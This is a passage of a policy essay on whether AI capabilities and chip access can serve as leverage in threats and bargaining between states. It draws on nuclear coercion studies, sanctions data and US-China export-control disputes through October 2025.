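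Kroenig (2013) replied in a blog debate that Sechser's dataset was the unreliable one. Almost nothing in it predicted success, not even conventional military strength or the stakes of the dispute, and some statistical models in the study's appendix implied that weaker states were better at coercion. Kroenig thought a dataset with such results must be flawed. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the 2017 book, raised the related problem that some findings may depend on which state a researcher labels the "challenger". In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the challenger could be the Soviet Union for placing missiles in Cuba or the United States for demanding their removal.

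Kroenig's result is fragile too. It rests on only 26 pairs of opponents, each entered twice, once from each side. The two entries are not independent, since one side's victory is usually the other's defeat. In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reran the analysis and corrected a coding error that had sorted the entries into 17 groups instead of 26, which made the result look more certain than it was. In the original analysis, the probability of seeing so strong a pattern by chance if superiority made no difference was about 0.3 per cent. Correcting the error and allowing for the small sample raised it to about 7 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent limit. They found a steadier link between victory and a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, but warned against strong conclusions from so few cases.

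Neither dataset can easily account for concessions made before any threat. Suppose a nuclear power has ten disputes, and in six of them the weaker state concedes before anyone makes a threat. The nuclear power threatens the four more stubborn opponents that remain, and one gives in. A researcher who counts threats will record a success rate of 25 per cent, although the nuclear power got its way in seven disputes out of ten. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for this effect. They found that a smaller share of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership (51 per cent, against 72 for other states), and a model that also estimated which states make threats gave much the same results. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, still thought that both camps had neglected the effect. They argued that when states can foresee a crisis and stay out of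 it, those that enter are well matched, so their arsenals don't predict the winner. When a threat surprises the target, as in the American demand for Japan's surrender in 1945, nuclear strength should matter more.

*Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) reviews documents from four crises that supporters of superiority often cite. It concludes that the leaders involved found superiority irrelevant at best, and sometimes a dangerous pressure. In 1962 the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and got the Soviet missiles removed from Cuba. But President Kennedy also promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, concessions that make it hard to attribute the outcome simply to the larger arsenal.

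*How to think about nuclear crises* (2019) suggests that the studies disagree because nuclear crises do not all follow the same logic, so the answer depends on which cases and methods a researcher picks. That seems right, and it makes any general claim about superior technology suspect. There is stronger evidence that a secure means of retaliation is valuable than that a lead beyond that point is. If AI works similarly, a state might gain more bargaining strength from making its forces hard to disable than from having the world's best model.

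### When did states trade weapons away?

Governments have had more success using weapons as bargaining chips. In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both building defences against ballistic missiles. Such defences give a rival a reason to build more missiles, because a state that can stop retaliation has less to fear from striking first. President Nixon's system, Safeguard, survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. The administration then argued that cancelling it would leave American negotiators with less to trade in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened that November.

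Moscow wanted a treaty on defences alone, while Washington also wanted to stop the rapid growth of Soviet offensive missiles. In May 1971 they agreed to deal with both. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which they signed a year later, limited each side to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and a five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The United States lost little by giving up its Safeguard defence system, because many scientists doubted that it would work and many towns did not want its nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. The only site was completed in 1975, and Congress voted to close it within months. Soviet leaders probably worried more about what American engineers might build next than about Safeguard itself.

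In 1973 Kissinger encouraged the Pentagon to keep developing long-range cruise missiles, partly so that the United States would have something to trade in the next round of talks. The armed services had shown little interest at first, but they came to want the missiles as the weapons became more accurate and proved fairly cheap, and they resisted tight limits. The SALT II treaty of 1979 still let the United States put the missiles on its bombers.

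The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had an even more powerful backer in Ronald Reagan, who announced the research programme in 1983. He hoped it would eventually protect the United States from nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Some advisers saw it as a bargaining chip, but Reagan did not. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered him a halving of long-range nuclear forces and the removal of intermediate-range missiles from Europe. The two even discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. In return, Gorbachev wanted the United States to keep SDI testing in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan had offered to share the finished system, but Gorbachev did not believe it, pointing out that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. Reagan refused to limit testing, and they went home without an agreement.

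Admirers of SDI credit it with bringing the Soviet Union back to arms talks in 1985 and showing Gorbachev that his country could not keep up. Critics think Reagan turned down the deepest nuclear cuts ever offered to protect a system that did not exist. The size of Gorbachev's offer at Reykjavik suggests that SDI did have bargaining value, but Reagan could not use it without giving up the programme. That value also fell, as Soviet scientists were advising Gorbachev that cheap countermeasures could defeat SDI, and in February 1987 he stopped making an agreement on intermediate-range missiles depend on it. The United States never deployed SDI as Reagan had imagined it.

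America's intermediate-range missiles in Europe are the clearest case of a successful bargaining chip. From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach any capital in Western Europe. In December 1979 the NATO allies announced that they would station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and offered to negotiate limits on both sides. Huge protests followed. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out, and they did not return to arms talks until 1985. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

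The deployment was only one cause of the treaty. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and an older Soviet leader might have held out for longer. NATO had also made the trade easier by saying publicly from the beginning that it would accept fewer missiles, or none, if the Soviet Union did the same. The missiles were already in place by the time the serious bargaining took place, so Moscow could not dismiss them as a plan. Some generals wanted to keep them, but host governments had voters who would be delighted to see them go.

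A good bargaining chip therefore has to worry the rival without becoming too valued at home to give up, and those two requirements conflict. To get money for a new weapon, its supporters must convince legislators that the country needs it. If they succeed, those legislators, and the contractors and officers who work on the weapon, will ask why anyone wants to give it away. Timing is also a problem, because an AI model may be out of date within a year, and NATO waited eight years between its decision and the treaty.

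### Showing a secret capability

Rivals could photograph missile bases from space, and NATO wanted the Soviet Union to know that it was going to deploy missiles. Many AI capabilities are more like a codebreaker's method, which works best when the target doesn't know about it. Such a capability can't provide leverage in a negotiation while it is secret, but revealing it can make it less effective. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) introduces the problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will automatically destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country. The Soviets delay announcing the device, so it doesn't deter an American general from ordering an attack.

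Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, studied how states decide whether to reveal secret military capabilities during long peacetime rivalries. An opponent who doesn't know about a capability won't make concessions because of it, but one who learns about it can prepare a defence. Earlier scholars mostly thought that states had little reason to reveal such secrets. Green and Long thought states were more likely to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when the opponent might be unable to counter it. A secret is less worth keeping if someone else will probably discover it or its owner can replace it, and an opponent who can't counter the capability gains little from knowing about it.

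A government can also reveal part of a capability. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines cases in which the United States did this, including stealth aircraft and the Homing Overlay Experiment. In that experiment's fourth test, in 1984, a US Army interceptor hit a dummy warhead in space. Congressional auditors later found that for earlier tests the Army had planned to set off an explosion if the interceptor came close but missed, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. They concluded that the Army had dropped this plan before the successful test, although it had heated the target to make it easier to find. A rival that knows about such tricks will discount later demonstrations, even honest ones.

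Cyber capabilities are especially hard to show safely. A state that breaks into an opponent's power grid to prove it can also shows the opponent where to look, and the opponent may be able to fix the weakness in days. AI finds weaknesses faster, so an attacker who loses one may soon have another. Green and Long would expect more signalling in that situation. But defenders can use similar models to find the same weaknesses. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission in April that nobody yet knew whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Lohn noted that organisations often install patches slowly, and that attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes and then attack whoever has not installed it.

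### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

The best recent illustration is a discovery about the cryptography that keeps internet traffic private. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate speed-up of the move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had privately told it of discoveries affecting systems in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

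In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

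No state was reported to have used the discovery in bargaining, and the announcements urged everyone to adopt the protection that would make the weaknesses useless. The case still shows how a state might make a secret capability believable without revealing how it works. A bluff is unlikely because a British agency with its own experts and reputation has confirmed the claim. The public now knows that the weaknesses exist, but nobody outside a small circle has received instructions for an attack.

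Keeping the weaknesses secret might have given the United States more leverage, because a government that could secretly read a counterpart's messages would have an advantage in any negotiation. Whether these weaknesses would allow that in practice is not public. Secrecy would also have been risky. Two companies had found weaknesses independently, so a third party might do the same, and American banks and government agencies use much of the same cryptography as everyone else. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reported that Chinese models had helped researchers in Finland and China find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. These were different weaknesses, but they make it less plausible that only American companies could find such flaws.

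The warning did cause harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. A US official had to reassure people that nobody was emptying their bank accounts. A government that hinted at such a capability to frighten a rival would probably also frighten its own citizens and allies, and the rival would immediately start replacing its cryptography.

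### Where AI differs from weapons

Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for the failure of nuclear threats only partly applies to AI. Unlike a nuclear warhead, which cannot capture a town, AI can help an army find targets, coordinate drones and take ground. A state can also use AI to do a small amount of harm. A threat to disable a port's computers for a day is much easier to believe than a threat to destroy the city around it, though the target may also find it easier to endure. These differences might make AI more useful than nuclear weapons for compellence. But Sechser's dataset showed no clear benefit from conventional superiority either, so a state whose army is stronger because of AI may still have trouble winning concessions.

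Much of what AI does for armed forces would make a poor threat. According to the Belfer Center's *AI and Geopolitics*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz expects most military uses of AI to be in supply, hiring and accounts rather than combat. An army that gets its spare parts on time is more dangerous in a long war, but its government can hardly use efficient logistics to threaten a rival.

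Another difference is ownership. The US government owned the missiles it gave up in the INF Treaty, and no business depended on them, but private companies own the leading American AI models. In the cryptography case, companies made the discovery, and the government had to work with them on how to announce it. A president who offered to restrict a frontier model in exchange for a foreign concession could expect the same lobbying that export restrictions provoke, and perhaps complaints from millions of users at home. Limits on AI will be harder to trade because a successful model has supporters from its first weeks on sale, whereas cruise missiles gained them only gradually.

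AI's military effect is also much harder to measure than a missile force. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's silos by satellite, and under the INF Treaty each stationed inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in the other. Even the size of a nuclear arsenal can be uncertain. Higgins and colleagues found estimates of Pakistan's that ranged from 24 to 90 weapons, and the estimate used affected who counted as superior to India. But a rival may not be able to inspect an AI system at all. Lohn pointed out that China could not test Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its ability to find software flaws, because the company had not made it generally available. China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do.

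Even a stolen copy would leave it mostly unclear how much military power AI gives a country. Horowitz argued that the countries that adopt a technology best, often not the ones that invented it, tend to win military competitions. Britain built the first aircraft carrier, but the United States used carriers far more effectively in the Pacific during the Second World War. A test score can show that one model finds more software flaws than another, but not whether the navy using that model has trained its officers, connected its data and changed its plans. Two governments could study the same evidence and sincerely disagree about which of them AI had made stronger, and their talks could fail as a result. A convincing demonstration could resolve the disagreement, but it would also give the weaker side time to prepare.

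## When is a threat or promise about AI believed?

A government can accept that another country's AI works and still refuse to make concessions for it. Its decision also depends on how it expects the supplier to act after a refusal and after an agreement. Simple arithmetic shows how these two expectations interact, and why an unreliable supplier has trouble making believable threats as well as promises.

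### A test for concessions

Suppose a supplier threatens to cut off a country's access to AI unless the country makes a concession. Let H be the harm a cut-off would do to the country, and D the cost to it of conceding. Let p be the chance, as the country's leaders see it, that the supplier will cut them off if they refuse. Let q be the chance that it will cut them off even if they comply. On average, refusing costs pH, while complying costs D plus qH. The country therefore does better to concede when

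(p − q) × H > D

Suppose H is 50, D is 20, p is 0.6 and q is 0.1. The country loses 30 on average if it refuses and 25 (20 + 5) if it complies, so it concedes. The left side of the formula is 25, which is more than 20. If the supplier then breaks a promise to another customer and q rises to 0.3, the left side falls to 15 and the country refuses, although the supplier is just as likely to carry out its threat as before.

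The supplier might respond by sounding tougher, but with q at 0.3 it would have to push p above 0.7. Once q reaches 0.6, even making the cut-off certain is not enough, because the gap between p and q can't be more than 0.4. Asking for less may be easier, since with q at 0.3 the country would still agree to a demand that cost it 14.

An offer works in much the same way. The country compares its chance of getting the chips if it makes the concession with its chance of getting them anyway. Suppose it values access at 50 and the concession at 20, and the two chances are 0.9 and 0.2. Conceding then gains it 0.7 × 50 = 35, which is more than 20, so it accepts. If the supplier is so eager to export that the second chance is 0.6, the gain falls to 15 and the country refuses. It also refuses if the supplier often fails to deliver, so that the first chance is only 0.5, because the gain is again 15.

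Leaders don't put numbers on these things, and pride or fear may lead them to ignore the averages. The test is still useful because it separates several reasons for refusing that look the same to outsiders.

### Why strength can undermine a threat

A stronger supplier can more easily carry out a threat, but it can also more easily come back with another demand after the other side gives in. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested this idea in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* by asking a nationally representative sample of Americans to react to a hypothetical confrontation with China. They varied China's relative power and its record of restraint. Greater power made China's threats more believable but its assurances less so, while a record of restraint made the assurances more believable. Respondents were more willing to go along with China's demands when they believed both the threats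 and the assurances.

People imagining a crisis may not reason as a cabinet does, but real governments have also feared that conceding would not protect them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up forbidden weapons, so he had little reason to cooperate. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, after repeatedly asking for and getting assurances that the United States would not try to remove him. In 2011 it joined a military intervention against his government. Any leader whom a great power asks to give up something valuable can now cite Libya as a reason to doubt its assurances.

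*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) describes an assurance dilemma, in which what a government does to strengthen its threat makes it harder to believe that it will hold back if the target complies. Pauly found that US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contained, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances of this kind. A supplier of AI faces the dilemma whenever it advertises how completely others depend on it, and a state with a decisive lead in AI would face it in an extreme form.

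### What each term depends on in AI

Threats to withdraw AI should be easier to believe than threats never to supply it, because a country can better judge the harm of losing a model it already uses. A ministry that has run its tax office on a foreign model for a year knows roughly how much work the model does, and can switch it off for a day to see what breaks. If the supplier has never provided the model, the country has only reports and demonstrations to judge by, and a convincing demonstration may give away the capability.

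The country will also ask what the supplier would lose by cutting it off. The supplier would lose sales immediately, but some losses would arrive years later. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment reported a worry that AI export controls could repeat what happened with American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped rival space industries grow. They also noted that Saudi Arabia, facing restrictions on American chips, had invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu. A supplier with a lot to lose will find it harder to make a threat believable in advance, but if it carries out the threat anyway, its losses are good evidence that it is serious.

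Because private companies run the models, a government also needs the legal power to make those companies cut off access. Few foreign ministries can doubt that Washington has some of this power, since it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, though it lifted the ban within three weeks. Its authority over other matters is weaker. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an executive order that month asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of safety testing before release. The government had reportedly planned on 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

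Private ownership also affects q, because a company may withdraw a model or change its terms even if its government is satisfied. Pauly noted that targets often face several parties who can punish them independently, and may doubt that giving in to one will protect them from the rest. The government making the demand can address this by showing that it controls the others. In an AI deal, this means getting the company's commitment as well as the government's.

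Smuggling and resale reduce the harm. In the opening example, suppose the country could replace two-fifths of what it lost through traders in other countries. H would fall from 50 to 30 and the left side of the test from 25 to 15, so the country would refuse. If the demand is about smuggling, a government that admits its firms resold chips may give the supplier new grounds to punish it. Pauly found that coercers can ease a target's fear of such punishment by telling it what they already know, so that a confession reveals nothing new.

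Vague demands make compliance harder and riskier. A country told to "stop helping our rival" can't tell when it has done enough, whereas one told to remove a named company's servers from its government network by March can. According to Cebul and colleagues, Iraq's Tariq Aziz complained to United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s that Iraq could go from meeting 20 per cent of their requirements to meeting 70 per cent and still be treated as if it had done nothing. Backing several demands with one penalty creates the same problem, since a country that meets two out of three may suffer as much as one that meets none. Pauly proposes attaching a separate part of the penalty to each demand. For example, a supplier could release one set of chip licences when the servers are gone and another when the country tightens its customs checks.

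Consistency matters because the official who makes a promise may not be the one who decides whether to keep it. In 2026 the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation no American company had received before. Chatham House reported that Anthropic's engineers were nevertheless helping the National Security Agency to use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A foreign government negotiating for access to that model would struggle to tell whose view would prevail.

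A change of administration can have the same effect. The Biden administration announced a worldwide system of AI export rules in January 2025, and that May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing them. A government that had spent those months changing its own laws to qualify for better treatment would have gained little. Frequent reversals also make a cut-off less frightening, because a country that expects one to last three weeks can wait.

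### How often do threats and sanctions work?

There are too few cases of AI coercion to calculate a success rate, so the nearest guide is the record of economic sanctions. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 cases from the First World War to 2000. Some involved more than one target or aim, which gave them 204 outcomes to judge. They scored each outcome from 1 to 4 for how far the sender got its way and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. By this standard, sanctions succeeded 70 times, or in 34 per cent of outcomes. A score of 9 means only that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal the sender partly achieved.

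In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition of Hufbauer's study and accepted only five, which would put the success rate at about 4 per cent. Of the other 35, Pape judged that force had settled 18, that there was no evidence the target had conceded in eight, that six were not really economic sanctions, and that three were unclear. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, responded, and Pape defended the lower count in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

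Much of the gap arises because the studies asked different questions. Hufbauer's team asked whether sanctions had helped, often alongside other pressure, while Pape asked whether they could win political concessions without force. Pape also left out trade disputes. He counts an American threat to China's trade over human rights as an economic sanction, but the same threat over copyright as part of a trade war. Many bargains over AI will concern tariffs, investment or market access, so the 4 per cent figure is probably too pessimistic a guide to them.

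Both studies give little weight to threats that worked without being carried out. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) tried to correct this in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* with the TIES dataset. It has 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat and nearly half concern trade alone. The success rate is 27 per cent if only a target's partial or full surrender counts as success. Including negotiated settlements raises it to 41 per cent, and also leaving out cases with no known outcome raises it to 56 per cent.

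Of the 576 successes on the broader definition, 262 came at the threat stage, so a count that left out that stage would miss nearly half of them. Threats succeeded in 46 per cent of the cases that ended at that stage, while sanctions succeeded in 37 per cent of the cases in which they were imposed. This comparison overstates how well threats work, because threats that failed and led to sanctions are counted only as sanctions cases. Sanctions by several countries together succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for those by one country. This matters for AI chips because several governments control parts of their production.

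Other counts fall in a similar range. The New York Times (2022) reported that 35 per cent of the aims in the Global Sanctions Database, which covers only imposed sanctions, were rated as completely achieved. Pauly cites estimates of 18, 29 and 31 per cent for American threats of all kinds. A government planning to use AI as a threat should expect to fail more often than not, unless it would accept a compromise.

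The size of the harm matters, as the test predicts. Successful sanctions in the Hufbauer study cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of its national income, and failed ones 1.6 per cent, excluding the extreme case of Iraq. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, which uses the TIES data, found that threats become much more effective as the expected cost to the target rises. For a country with a national income of $500 billion, 3.3 per cent is $16.5 billion a year. Losing one supplier's models would probably cost most such countries much less than that today, although losing access to all advanced chips could come closer over several years.

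The size of the demand also matters, and so does the relationship between the two governments. These are the success rates that Hufbauer and colleagues found for different aims, according to how well the two sides had got on beforehand:

| What the sender wanted | All cases | Cordial relations | Neutral relations | Antagonistic relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 51% | 50% | 68% | 13% |
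| A change of regime, or democracy | 31% | 46% | 22% | 15% |
| An end to a minor military adventure | 21% | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| A weaker military | 31% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Another major change of policy | 30% | 56% | 29% | 0% |
| All aims | 34% | 46% | 33% | 19% |

Some of these percentages rest on only a few cases. The 40 per cent for weakening an antagonist's military is also misleading, because it includes the two world wars. Across all aims, seven of the nine successes against antagonists involved military force or the threat of it.

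### Why allies give way more often than rivals

Governments are keener to use economic pressure on rivals but get more out of using it on allies, a pattern the political scientist Daniel Drezner called the sanctions paradox. He argues that both sides are thinking about their next dispute. A country that gives in to a rival hands it an advantage for later and looks like an easy target. Giving in to an ally is less risky because the country expects fewer serious quarrels with it. For the same reasons, the country applying the pressure will accept heavy costs to hurt a rival but not an ally.

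In the test, the fear of future disputes adds to D. With the opening numbers, a country concedes as long as D is below 25. Suppose it would lose 20 now by conceding. If the other side is an ally, and the country expects to lose another 2 later because of this small victory, D is 22 and it concedes. If the other side is a rival and the expected later loss is 10, D is 30 and it refuses. A rival's assurances are also less believable, so q is probably higher.

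Drezner compared American efforts to stop the two Koreas from building nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s the United States quietly threatened South Korea, its ally, with economic penalties, and South Korea gave up its attempt. In the early 1990s North Korea faced roughly similar losses but would not accept all the American demands without substantial rewards. Russia's pressure on other former Soviet republics in the 1990s followed the same pattern. Russia pressured unfriendly republics more often, but friendly ones conceded far more. Pressure on friends also tends to be quiet, so the best-known cases are mostly failures against enemies.

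A government that routinely threatened its allies would probably succeed less often than the 46 per cent rate with cordial countries suggests. Drezner's own theory holds that governments threaten allies only when the ally would lose a great deal and the sender would lose little, so that rate comes from disputes that senders had chosen carefully. Routine threats would also damage relationships the sender needs. Hufbauer and colleagues warned that a sender should value its alliances as much as it expects its targets to.

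For AI, the theory suggests that a supplier's threat to cut off access is most likely to work against a friendly, dependent state, over an issue that state doesn't care much about. But other friendly states will be watching, and each may raise its own estimate of q.

### Contracts, treaties and copies held abroad

A supplier with a poor record can try to make its promise harder to break. The simplest way is a contract that lets the customer claim compensation if the company stops the service without good reason. Contracts protect customers reasonably well if the company changes its mind, but much less if its government orders it to stop, because export law takes priority and commercial contracts usually excuse a supplier that has received such an order.

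A treaty binds the government itself but usually allows it to withdraw. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, each time with six months' notice. A country could use a similar notice period in an AI agreement to find another supplier and move its systems. This would reduce the harm of a broken promise, but the supplier could still break it. A customer might also insist on paying monthly, so that a supplier that broke its promise would lose future income.

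The supplier could give a much stronger guarantee by placing a copy of the model weights on the customer's territory, with the chips to run them, but it would then lose its leverage over that version and have to trust the customer not to leak it. A trustee in a third country could instead hold the copy and release it only if the supplier cut off service, an arrangement some companies already use for the source code of important software. Both sides would have to trust the trustee, and the copy would become outdated unless the supplier kept replacing it.

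A supplier cannot keep threatening to revoke access once it has made that access irrevocable, but it can keep the threat until the customer complies and then hand over something permanent. In the opening example, q would drop to zero and the left side of the test would rise from 25 to 30. The customer could believe the supplier's promise because the supplier would have nothing to threaten with next time.

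### Hardware that a supplier cannot switch off

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, proposed a way to give a state lasting use of a model without letting it copy the weights. They would seal each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. The developer would encrypt its model so that only those devices could unlock it. The state would own the devices and could question the model without the developer reading its questions, but it could not remove the model's safeguards. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip.

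Whether the supplier could revoke this access would depend on who controlled the rules inside the device. Its owner could block any shutdown signal, so Petrie and colleagues pointed out that a reliable off-switch requires a chip that stops working when its licence expires, unless an authority sends a new one. The same hardware can therefore give a country permanent access or require it to renew permission every few months.

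To prevent a shutdown, the device would need basic rules that always allowed certain work, such as running one approved model with its safeguards, even without a licence. Petrie and colleagues compared such rules to a bill of rights. Another possibility is to require several governments to approve any change, so that none could disable the chips alone. Software updates would need the same care, because a supplier that controlled them could use them to cut off a customer. The proposal suggests that devices might stop working if their owners did not install an update about every three months.

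The technology could also strengthen threats. The time a chip takes to answer a signal from a known location shows roughly where it is, since a fast reply means it can't be far away. This usually identifies the country rather than the building, but that could be enough to reveal that the chip was smuggled abroad. The hardware could also enforce a customer's promises, as an owner could lock its chips into agreed rules for a fixed period and prove this to others. But the hardware can't show how people use a model's answers, such as whether someone who learns of a software flaw intends to fix it or exploit it.

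In April 2025 this was still a design, though some parts existed. Nvidia sold chips that could encrypt the data they were processing, but not yet for jobs spread across many chips. Researchers had also built a prototype for testing a model without revealing either the model or the test. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible. They expected it to take several years to develop cases that could resist a hostile government and software that could check complicated claims, and thought early versions might have to be less secure.

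Permanence itself causes some of the difficulties. If the basic rules contain a mistake, the supplier may have no reliable way to correct it, because it cannot force the owner to install a new version. A model that everyone considered safe at approval may prove dangerous years later. The customer also has to trust that the manufacturer left no hidden way in. Petrie and colleagues suggested publishing the designs and letting foreign experts take sample chips apart to check them, which chipmakers and their governments may not welcome.

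Even perfect hardware would guarantee a country only the model and chips it already had. It would therefore be worth most to a country that needed a dependable system for public services, and much less to one trying to keep up with frontier AI.

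## What has AI leverage achieved between the United States and China?

The United States has won few documented concessions from China by controlling AI chips. China has used its control over minerals to get several American export controls delayed or reversed, but it has never got the most important ones lifted. Since late 2025, the two governments have mostly agreed to mutual restraint for a few months at a time.

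### Slowing a rival or striking a deal

The American government can keep its chip controls to slow China's progress in AI, or relax them in exchange for something it wants more. Officials have often wanted the same control to serve both purposes.

An export control that Washington will keep whatever China does gives China no reason to concede, however much it hurts. But it does give China a reason to build its own chips, and the better those get, the less harm Washington can threaten later.

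The United States' willingness to bargain over chip export controls also makes it harder to slow China's AI progress. Every chip sold as part of a bargain adds to the computing power that the controls were meant to limit. And if China regains access to a chip by retaliating, it will probably retaliate against the next control as well.

### From the first controls to the gallium ban

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. It asked for nothing in return. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the month before that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) quotes Sullivan describing export controls as "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. The controls differed from coercion in that China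 had no way to make the costs stop. When Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, visited Beijing in August 2023, Chinese officials asked her to ease the controls. She refused, saying that the United States did not negotiate on matters of national security.

China responded to US export controls by requiring export licences, from August 2023, for gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in chips and military electronics. The United States expanded its controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024, according to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, wrote that the December 2024 rule was meant to "impair the capability" to produce advanced chips.

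China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in principle. It also tightened its checks on graphite and barred sales of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

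Neither side conceded anything in this round, and the ban stayed in force for almost a year. But China now had something it could later suspend, which it had lacked when the chip controls began. The ban was useful in bargaining because it was already in place and China would lose fairly little by giving it up.

### Rare earths and the H20

The next round began with tariffs rather than AI. In April 2025 President Trump raised American tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China raised its own to 125 per cent. On 4 April China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. That month Washington told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. Nvidia warned investors that the decision could cost it $5.5 billion.

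The rare-earth controls did damage much faster than restrictions on AI chips, which set a country back only gradually. Carmakers cannot finish cars without magnets, and in May Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it could not get enough of them.

In Geneva in May, the United States and China cut their tariffs on each other's goods to 30 and 10 per cent respectively for 90 days, and China agreed to suspend the other countermeasures it had taken since early April. American officials soon complained that magnets were still not arriving, and China objected to new American guidance that discouraged companies anywhere from using AI chips made by Huawei, its leading chip designer. Washington then restricted exports of chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engine parts to China. In London in June, the two sides agreed that China would speed up its rare-earth licences and the United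 States would remove those export restrictions. American companies were selling the software again in early July.

Nvidia then announced in mid-July that the government had promised to license sales of its H20 chip to China. Officials gave conflicting explanations. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had told Congress in June that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths, but in July he called the H20 a negotiating chip that the United States had used in Geneva and London. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied the decision directly to the magnet deal, but also said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology.

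If the United States allowed H20 sales in exchange for magnets, China had forced a concession. If the chip was harmless, banning it had never been worth much. If sales make China dependent, the United States should have wanted them whether or not it got any magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for lifting the ban, so China's control of minerals was not the only pressure behind the decision.

In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China. The payment was odd as a security measure, because it does not make a dangerous chip any safer. It wasn't a Chinese concession either, since two American companies agreed to pay it.

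### The truce in South Korea

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China responded on 9 October with its broadest mineral controls yet. Some foreign manufacturers would have needed Beijing's permission to export products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Chinese officials would also have reviewed, case by case, supplies for advanced chips and for AI research with military potential. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff from 1 November.

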